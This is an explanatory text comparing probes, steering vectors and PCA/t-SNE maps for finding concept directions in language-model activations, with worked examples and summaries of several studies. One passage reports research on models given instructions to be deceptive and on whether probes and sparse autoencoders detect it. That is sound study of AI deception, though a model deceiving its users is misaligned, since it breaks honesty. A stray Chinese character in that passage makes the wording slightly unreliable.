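Even if the model uses the concept and the data contain no confound, the direction that predicts best may differ from the direction that represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023) make this argument in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements that the next section covers. The argument requires only a second property whose direction is not perpendicular to the concept's.

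Suppose a model represents pleasantness along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). Pleasantness adds (1, 0) to a sentence's embedding, and unpleasantness subtracts it. Formality adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8), and informality subtracts the same amount. The data contain equal numbers of sentences with each of the four combinations, so formality and pleasantness are uncorrelated.

| Sentence | Embedding | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0.8, −0.6) |
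|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, formal | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Pleasant, informal | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unpleasant, formal | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Unpleasant, informal | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The pleasant sentences average (1, 0) and the unpleasant ones (−1, 0), so difference of means gives (2, 0), which is exactly the pleasantness direction. But it classifies these sentences poorly, because formality affects the scores so much that the unpleasant formal sentence scores higher than the pleasant informal one. A cut-off at 0 classifies only half the sentences correctly.

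*Logistic regression*, a common probe for two classes, chooses weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. When a line can separate the classes, as here, unpenalised logistic regression ends up with the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. That direction is (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to formality. It classifies every sentence correctly but is 37 degrees from the pleasantness direction.

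The direction from ridge regression tilts in the same way, by an amount that depends on the penalty λ. If we fit it to these four sentences, with pleasant as 1 and unpleasant as −1, its angle from the pleasantness direction is 37 degrees for λ = 0, 21 degrees for λ = 10 and 4 degrees for λ = 100. Cross-validation selects the λ that predicts best, which would be small here, so the tilt would remain.

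The tilt matters most for interventions. Moving the activations one unit along (0.8, −0.6) raises pleasantness by 1.25 and lowers formality by 0.75, whereas moving them one unit along (1, 0) raises only pleasantness. The move along (1, 0) may still have side effects if later layers compute formality as the dot product of the activations with (0.6, 0.8), because that dot product rises by 0.6. Kozlowski and colleagues found such effects in real models. When they shifted tokens along one semantic direction, other features changed in proportion to the cosine between the directions.

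Difference of means has the opposite weakness: a confound can shift its direction. If three quarters of the pleasant sentences are formal and three quarters of the unpleasant ones are informal, the difference of means becomes (3.2, 1.6), which is 27 degrees from pleasantness, towards formality. Logistic regression still gives (0.8, −0.6). Difference of means is therefore better for finding a concept's own direction when the classes are well matched, but regression is less affected by a confound that the embeddings represent separately.

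Marks and Tegmark also describe a corrected difference of means, multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This is linear discriminant analysis, the method used on the wasps. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, it gives the same direction as logistic regression. They use the corrected version to classify new items from the same dataset and the plain one for other datasets.

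We saw the same trade-off earlier in the five sentences A to E, where the regression arrow predicted the ratings much better than the arrow between the averages but still wasn't the concept's own direction. In real embeddings we don't know that direction in advance, so we can't check either probe against it. We can measure the angle between the two probes, and a large angle means that at least one of them reflects something besides the concept.

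### Similar accuracy, different directions

Two studies measured how much such directions differ in practice. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* fitted probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two datasets, one of 4,997 questions from Twitter and one of 971 from Reddit. It used two language models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

Logistic regression and a second fitted classifier, a support vector machine, found almost the same direction, with a cosine close to 1. Difference of means did not agree with them nearly as well:

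| Comparison | AUROC | Cosine between directions | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted probes and difference of means, Twitter | About 0.85–0.9 and 0.8 | Mostly below 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Fitted probes and difference of means, Reddit | Similar for both | About 0.5 | About 0.6 |
| Same type of probe, fitted on different datasets | 0.7–0.8 on the other dataset | 0.2–0.4 | Moderate, often 0.5 or lower for fitted probes |

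A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance in thousands of dimensions. The probes from the two datasets share something, which is why each works on the other's questions, but they pick out largely different examples. The study compared the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical. The number of questions on both lists, divided by the number on either, was often below 0.2. In those cases, the lists shared less than a third of their questions, compared with about a fifth for two random lists.

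The highest-ranked examples from the Reddit data suggest why. Those for the Reddit direction tended to be long arguments built around a series of rhetorical questions, while those for the Twitter direction tended to be short, sharp questions. The Twitter direction ranked a paragraph of legal advice that ended with a joke first, and the Reddit direction ranked it 230th. The top 1% of examples averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, both far above the dataset's average of 58.5.

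The study concludes that there is no single direction for rhetorical questions. The different rankings are better evidence for this than the cosines, because two directions with a low cosine can still give similar predictions. The arrow 78 degrees from the best direction was an earlier example. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since the Reddit training set had only 384 questions. Fitting the same probe on two random halves of one dataset would show how much directions differ from sampling noise alone.

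Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar check on *steering vectors*, which are directions used for interventions. Braun computed each vector as the difference between average activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. For most of the 36 behaviours Braun studied in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, so sampling noise was small.

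The wording of the prompts made a much bigger difference. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, for example with or without instructions, worked examples or the answer already filled in. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. One reason is that some vectors came from activations recorded just before the answer and others from those recorded on it, and the model computes different things at these two positions.

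Despite this, all seven types were about equally effective on average, and none was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Results for individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. With every type, steering moved 29% to 43% of test questions in the wrong direction.

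Braun found that behaviours tended to be hard to steer when the differences within individual pairs pointed in inconsistent directions, or when the two kinds of activations overlapped when projected onto the steering vector. This suggests that no single direction represents these behaviours well. We can check our own pairs of pleasant and unpleasant sentences for inconsistent directions by measuring the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference.

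One result in the thesis shows how easily training fit can mislead. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two kinds of activations overlapped along the steering vector but separated completely along the direction from linear discriminant analysis. Braun fitted that direction to the same 1,000 activations used in the comparison. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so some direction would separate 1,000 of them under almost any labelling.

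## How visual search and fitted probes compare on the same data

Several studies have used both maps and probes on the same embeddings. In general, the probes detected concepts that weren't visible in the maps, while the maps showed how the data were arranged, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Other experiments have compared people's judgments with statistical calculations on simpler plots.

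### t-SNE plots beside classifier accuracy

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, compared t-SNE plots with probe accuracy for the three properties in their title. They used 768-number embeddings from BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. Their complexity data resemble our running example, because 20 people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. They split the English sentences at the average rating into 592 complex and 592 simple sentences. For ambiguity, they used 922 image captions, half of them with ambiguous verbs.

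Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can fit curved boundaries as well as straight ones. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on only the words in each sentence. The complexity probes consistently beat this baseline. The ambiguity probes beat guessing but not the baseline, so their accuracy was not evidence that the models represent ambiguity. They note that sentence length may confound the complexity result, since the complex sentences were about 1.8 times as long as the simple ones.

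When they coloured t-SNE plots by class, they found three combinations:

- clear clusters and high accuracy
- no clusters and high accuracy
- no clusters and low accuracy

Someone who looked only at the map would get the second case wrong. One plot also had two obvious clusters that did not match the two classes. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore advise running a probe before looking for clusters in a t-SNE plot.

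They say the fourth combination, clear clusters with low accuracy, is impossible if the probe is properly optimised. This is nearly true for new items drawn at random from the same source. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so if each class forms its own cluster, most items must have neighbours of the same class in the full space. A classifier that gave each new item the label of its nearest neighbours would then do well.

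But there are at least four ways to get clear clusters and a low held-out score:

- *The probe is linear and the classes are not separable by a straight cut.* If unpleasant sentences form a ring around a small core of pleasant ones, any straight cut that leaves the core on one side has at most half the ring on the other. With equal numbers in each class, no linear probe can exceed 75%.
- *The new items come from new groups.* Suppose each of our 20 stories forms a cluster, and all its sentences are either pleasant or unpleasant. The map will show 20 clusters of a single colour. A probe that has only learned to recognise the stories will be right about half the time on new ones.
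- *Someone used the labels to choose the items.* Bhattacharya and colleagues demonstrated this themselves. They took the two most distant captions from opposite classes, then kept the half of each class that was closest to its own extreme or furthest from the other. The full set showed no clusters, and its probe accuracy was 58%, below the baseline's 66%. The selected half formed clear clusters.
- *The fit fails.* On one grammar task, the accuracy for one type of BERT embedding dropped suddenly at the fifth layer, where the embeddings were unusually short. The paper suggests that this made the probe harder to optimise. t-SNE adjusts its neighbourhood widths to the data, so shrinking all the embeddings equally would not change the map.

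The third case is the easiest to produce by accident. An analyst makes a similar selection by dropping "unclear" sentences because they lie among points of the other colour.

### PCA plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark began with maps, then tested what they saw with probes and interventions. They studied the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of language models from 2023. They wrote statements from fixed templates, such as the false statement "The city of Baghdad is in China."

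To choose which activations to plot, they took pairs of prompts, one ending in a true statement and the other in a false one. They swapped activations from one prompt into the other and recorded which swaps changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false. Swapping activations at the end of the statement had a large effect, so they plotted the activations at the closing punctuation mark.

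In the two larger models, the first two principal components separated true statements from false ones in each template dataset, even though PCA had not used the labels. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by wording instead, for example by whether they contained "eighty".

The plots also showed that true and false statements did not always separate in the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the axis for the same statements with "not" added. The axes for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" pointed in opposite directions in that model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

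The explanation that Marks and Tegmark suggest involves two features. One is truth, and the other might be whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are. In plain statements, the true ones pair associated things. In negated statements, the false ones do:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |
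| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

If both features are equally strong, the plain statements separate along (1, 1) and the negated ones along (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Making one feature three times as strong as the other changes the angle, and with it the accuracy of a probe fitted only to plain statements:

| Strength of truth : association | Angle between the two axes | Accuracy on negated statements |
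|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 143° | 0% |
| 1 : 1 | 90° | 50% (all scores are 0) |
| 3 : 1 | 37° | 100% |

In all three cases, the probe would classify new plain statements perfectly, so we couldn't tell the cases apart from its accuracy on them, but we could from a map of both sets. The 13-billion-parameter model appears to go through all three arrangements, since the axes for cities and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers.

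Testing a probe on negations can also reveal the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann first found it this way, in earlier work that Marks and Tegmark cite, when truth probes failed on statements containing "not". The maps added a likely reason for the failure and a remedy, which was to fit the probe to statements and their negations together.

### What the probes and interventions added

The remedy improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets, mostly on other negated statements. In the two larger models, probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A shared confound is less likely because the two subjects are so different.

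Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their truth probes were detecting probable text instead of true text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a statement's truth and its probability correlated at 0.95 for statements about Spanish vocabulary but −0.89 for their negations. Probes fitted to distinguish probable from improbable text did well where this correlation was strongly positive but worse than chance on some datasets where it was negative, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

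The interventions pushed the activations along each probe's direction while the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true statements true, or the reverse.

| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
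|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
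| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but their effects in the smaller model differed by a factor of four or more in most rows. The direction that predicts best is not necessarily the one that changes the output most (see the previous section).

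The lesson from the maps was only partly right. Adding negations to the cities data made the interventions stronger in nearly every case. But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data greatly weakened them in the 13-billion-parameter model. With difference of means, the effects fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53, even though the probes became more accurate. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

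In the last row, difference-of-means probes fitted to probable and improbable text had intervention effects as high as 0.70, although they detected truth poorly. This may be because truth and probability are closely linked in the Spanish statements. A strong intervention effect on one dataset therefore does not show that a direction represents the intended concept.

### How the choice of statements made truth visible

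The clear separation in these plots depended on which statements were used. Marks and Tegmark limited the number comparisons to numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. They restricted the range "for the sake of visualization". When they included numbers down to one, the sizes of the numbers dominated the top components.

Other choices also helped. They sampled countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They plotted the punctuation mark instead of the last word of the statement, where the points sometimes clustered by word regardless of truth. They also subtracted each dataset's average, which removes any constant difference between, say, plain and negated statements.

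Because of this, the plots don't show how often a concept will be visible in a map of ordinary text. This doesn't make the separation spurious, though. We used the same technique when we restricted our 200 sentences to short ones about family visits.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked each model to judge statements as true or false, with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. For statements about cities, PCA maps of the Llama model started to separate true from false at layer 8 and separated them almost completely by layer 14, whatever the instruction. For two collections of more varied claims, true and false statements stayed mixed on the maps at every layer.

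The paper's explanation is that differences in vocabulary and grammar dominate the variance in varied text. Another possible reason is that Llama's own answers were less reliable on that text. Without special instructions, it judged about 75% of the varied claims correctly, compared with 97% of the simple template statements.

Probes fitted to template statements still worked on new kinds of statement. At layer 16 of the Llama model, logistic regression averaged 71–77% accuracy across datasets, and a method that allows for negation averaged 79–86%. Long and colleagues give no separate figures for the varied claims, so we can't tell exactly how well the probes did where the maps failed.

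These probes also predicted the answer the model was supposed to give. Under the deceptive instruction, that answer was the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. High accuracy in that condition therefore can't show which of the two the activations represent.

Long and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, to find structure that PCA missed. At each layer they plotted the two features that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and the points formed distinct clusters at layers 16 and 32. However, they選 these two features from about 128,000 per layer in the Llama model because they differed between the instructions. The clusters also separate the two instructions rather than true and false claims, so they do not show that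 sparse autoencoders succeeded at the task on which PCA failed.

### More than one direction for truth

A linear probe gives one direction and a flat map shows two dimensions, but more directions may affect the same answer. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions in five models. Each direction had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed. The search also penalised changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

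They then tested 64 random mixtures of the directions in each set, using only positive weights. These are the average percentages of answers that switched:

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
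| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, at least five perpendicular directions could change the answer. A researcher who found one with a probe could easily mistake it for the only one. Even when a probe is accurate and a map shows a clear gradient, there may be several more directions that neither reveals.

It is less certain that all five directions represent truth, because some may only affect the choice between "Yes" and "No". In this task the correct answer is "Yes" for every true statement and "No" for every false one, and the search rewarded any direction that changed the answer. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help separate the two possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

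### Low-dimensional pictures that fit only familiar data

Researchers often use PCA maps to explain how a model works. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations by making a model compute with only the dimensions that the map shows.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second layer does this by comparing two sets of embeddings, called keys and queries. The researchers plotted these using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and coloured the points by nesting depth. One of the main directions separated odd depths from even ones. Overall, the structure resembled a known, human-written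 method for the task.

They then reduced the keys and queries to their first few dimensions and ran the model again. With four dimensions, the reduced model made almost exactly the same predictions as the full model on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the full model was still nearly perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, the reduced model did badly on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the full model handled correctly.

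The same thing happened in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the reduced models matched the full ones better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Reducing one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

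One likely reason is that the main dimensions came from familiar data. Another is that some features account for little variance but still matter in unfamiliar cases. For the bracket model, the distinction between odd and even depths may be enough for most familiar strings, but new ones require finer distinctions.

The study shows that a low-dimensional picture can account for nearly all of a model's behaviour in every test on familiar data and still leave out something that affects its behaviour on other data. For our 200 sentences, that would be a reason to test a gradient on other kinds of text, such as dialogue or news reports, before treating it as general. The study did not fit probes, so it doesn't show that they would have done better. A probe fitted only to familiar data could also fail on new data, as the truth probes did on negations.

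### People compared with statistical tests

In the studies so far, the researchers judged their own plots. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* compares statistical tests with the judgments of 443 people recruited online, who picked the odd plot out of lineups of 20. The plots showed residuals, the differences between actual values and a regression's predictions. Residuals should have no pattern if the regression is adequate. Some of the real plots contained a curve, and in others the points were more spread out in some places than elsewhere.

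Over the main set of lineups, the tests designed for each pattern found it much more often than people did:

| Pattern | Found by the test | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

People found only one pattern that the tests missed, a strong butterfly shape in a plot of 50 points. Its p-value was 0.026 from the lineup and 0.056 from the test.

The paper argues that the tests are too sensitive because they flag departures too small to matter in practice. This is plausible, but the judgement rests largely on example plots in which the weaker patterns are hard to see. The comparison therefore favours people, because it partly judges whether a departure matters by whether it is visible. Using a stricter significance level for the tests did not reproduce people's decisions, so the observers were not simply acting as a stricter version of the test.

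People had a clearer advantage when nobody had specified the pattern in advance. The test for curves has a setting that limits how complicated a curve it can detect, and at the usual setting it was much worse at detecting a wave with several bends. Raising the setting largely solved the problem, but an analyst has to know to do so, while the observers needed no such setting. The observers were biased, though: they were slightly better at noticing a spread that narrowed in one direction than one that narrowed in the other.

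*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* also describes an earlier experiment by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook. People using lineups detected the effect of a single variable about as well as the standard test when the data were clean, and much better than the test when contaminated data broke its assumptions.

If these results carry over to coloured maps, a gradient that strangers can pick out of a lineup will nearly always pass a shuffling test too, but a gradient can pass that test and still be too faint to see.

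### When intuition beats the calculation

In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked people to estimate the relationship between two quantities, such as time on social media and hours of sleep. Participants gave their best guess and their confidence, looked at a plot of 7, 15 or 30 points, and then answered again. The researchers compared the second answers with those of two programs that applied Bayes' rule. One program used the participant's first answer as its prior, and the other used an uninformative prior.

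People were less accurate overall, but they often beat both programs when the sample was misleading. They seemed to discount data that conflicted with what they already believed. They were also overconfident, and their answers varied more than the programs' did.

Misleading samples are common at these sizes. If two quantities are unrelated, the correlation in a random sample will be further from zero than these values one time in twenty:

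| Points | Correlation exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.14 |

With 200 sentences, there is much less random error for intuition to correct. The study's design also favoured people's existing beliefs, because Koonchanok and colleagues set the "true" relationships by averaging the opinions of 61 other people recruited online. A participant who ignored the data and relied on common sense would therefore often be close to the right answer. Common sense is little help in predicting where pleasantness lies in a model's activations. A researcher who expects a gradient and discounts evidence against it is also relying on prior belief, but with no assurance that the belief is correct.

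### Curves, duplicates and mislabelled items

A single score can hide shapes that are obvious on a map. Lee and colleagues' survey, for example, lists days of the week among the concepts that models arrange in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, we can fit a linear probe to their numbers, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday:

| Day | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3.0 |
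| Tuesday | 2 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 2.2 |
| Thursday | 4 | 4.0 |
| Friday | 5 | 5.8 |
| Saturday | 6 | 6.2 |
| Sunday | 7 | 5.0 |

The probe for "later in the week" misorders the days even though its R² of 0.66 looks good. It puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday because the days lie on a circle, where Sunday and Monday are neighbours. A map of the plane containing the circle would make this clear immediately. We could also find the circle by fitting two directions, one for each of its axes, but only if we thought of trying a circle.

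A map also exposes duplicates quickly. Suppose 195 of our sentences show no relationship between pleasantness and the first principal component. The other five are copies of one advertisement, which lies 20 standard deviations from the rest along that component and has a pleasantness rating two standard deviations above average. The correlation over all 200 is 0.29, an R² of 0.08. An ordinary shuffling test would find this highly significant, but the test is only valid if the sentences are independent, and the five copies are not. The map would show a cloud of mixed colours and one bright clump far away, rather than a gradual change in colour.

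Visual search has less of an advantage in finding mislabelled items. If someone typed 1.4 instead of 6.4 for "Her brother came home safe", the sentence would stand out as a dark point in a bright region if the map had a clear gradient. But even when the map does not show the concept, we could sort the sentences by the difference between their recorded ratings and a probe's held-out predictions. If the probe predicted 5.9 for this sentence, the difference would be 4.5 points, and the sentence would appear near the top of the list.

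Searching by eye is also limited to shapes that are visible in two or three dimensions. The first 50 principal components give 1,225 flat maps, one for each pair. If each axis of a circle is spread evenly over its own four components, even the best of these maps will show the circle at half its size, mixed with everything else that varies along the same components. No flat map could show all five perpendicular directions that Yu and colleagues found. Striking shapes found by eye are therefore evidence that such shapes exist, but not of how common they are.

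### Which tool suits which task

None of these studies compared a probe's direction with one that people found by eye on a map coloured by a continuous rating. The studies of language models mostly used two classes, and the experiments with independent observers used ordinary statistical plots.

Researchers could compare visual search and fitted probes directly by adding a known direction to real embeddings, giving people and a probe the same rated items, and measuring how far each answer is from the true direction. Varying the direction's strength would show how strong it must be for people to see it and for the probe to find it. Until someone does this, the recommendations below rest partly on indirect evidence.

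| Task | Better tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether embeddings contain a concept | Probe on the full embedding, with a baseline | Bhattacharya and colleagues found high accuracy without visible clusters, and the multilingual study found languages that the main components hid |
| Noticing that a concept has different directions in different subsets | Map first, then a probe tested on each subset | Marks and Tegmark saw statements and their negations separate along different axes |
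| Finding a direction that changes the output | Several kinds of probe, each tested by intervention | Marks and Tegmark found very different effects from probes with similar accuracy |
| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data | Neither alone; test on unfamiliar data | Friedman and colleagues found that reduced models matched the full ones only on familiar data |
| Detecting a weak pattern of a known kind | Statistical test | The tests in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* found more patterns than people did |
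| Detecting a pattern that nobody has specified | Map, followed by a lineup | People in the same study needed no advance description of the pattern |
| Finding circles, duplicates and stray clumps | Map | The worked examples above; no direct comparison with probes |
| Finding mislabelled items | Probe errors, with a map if it shows the concept | The worked example above; no direct comparison |
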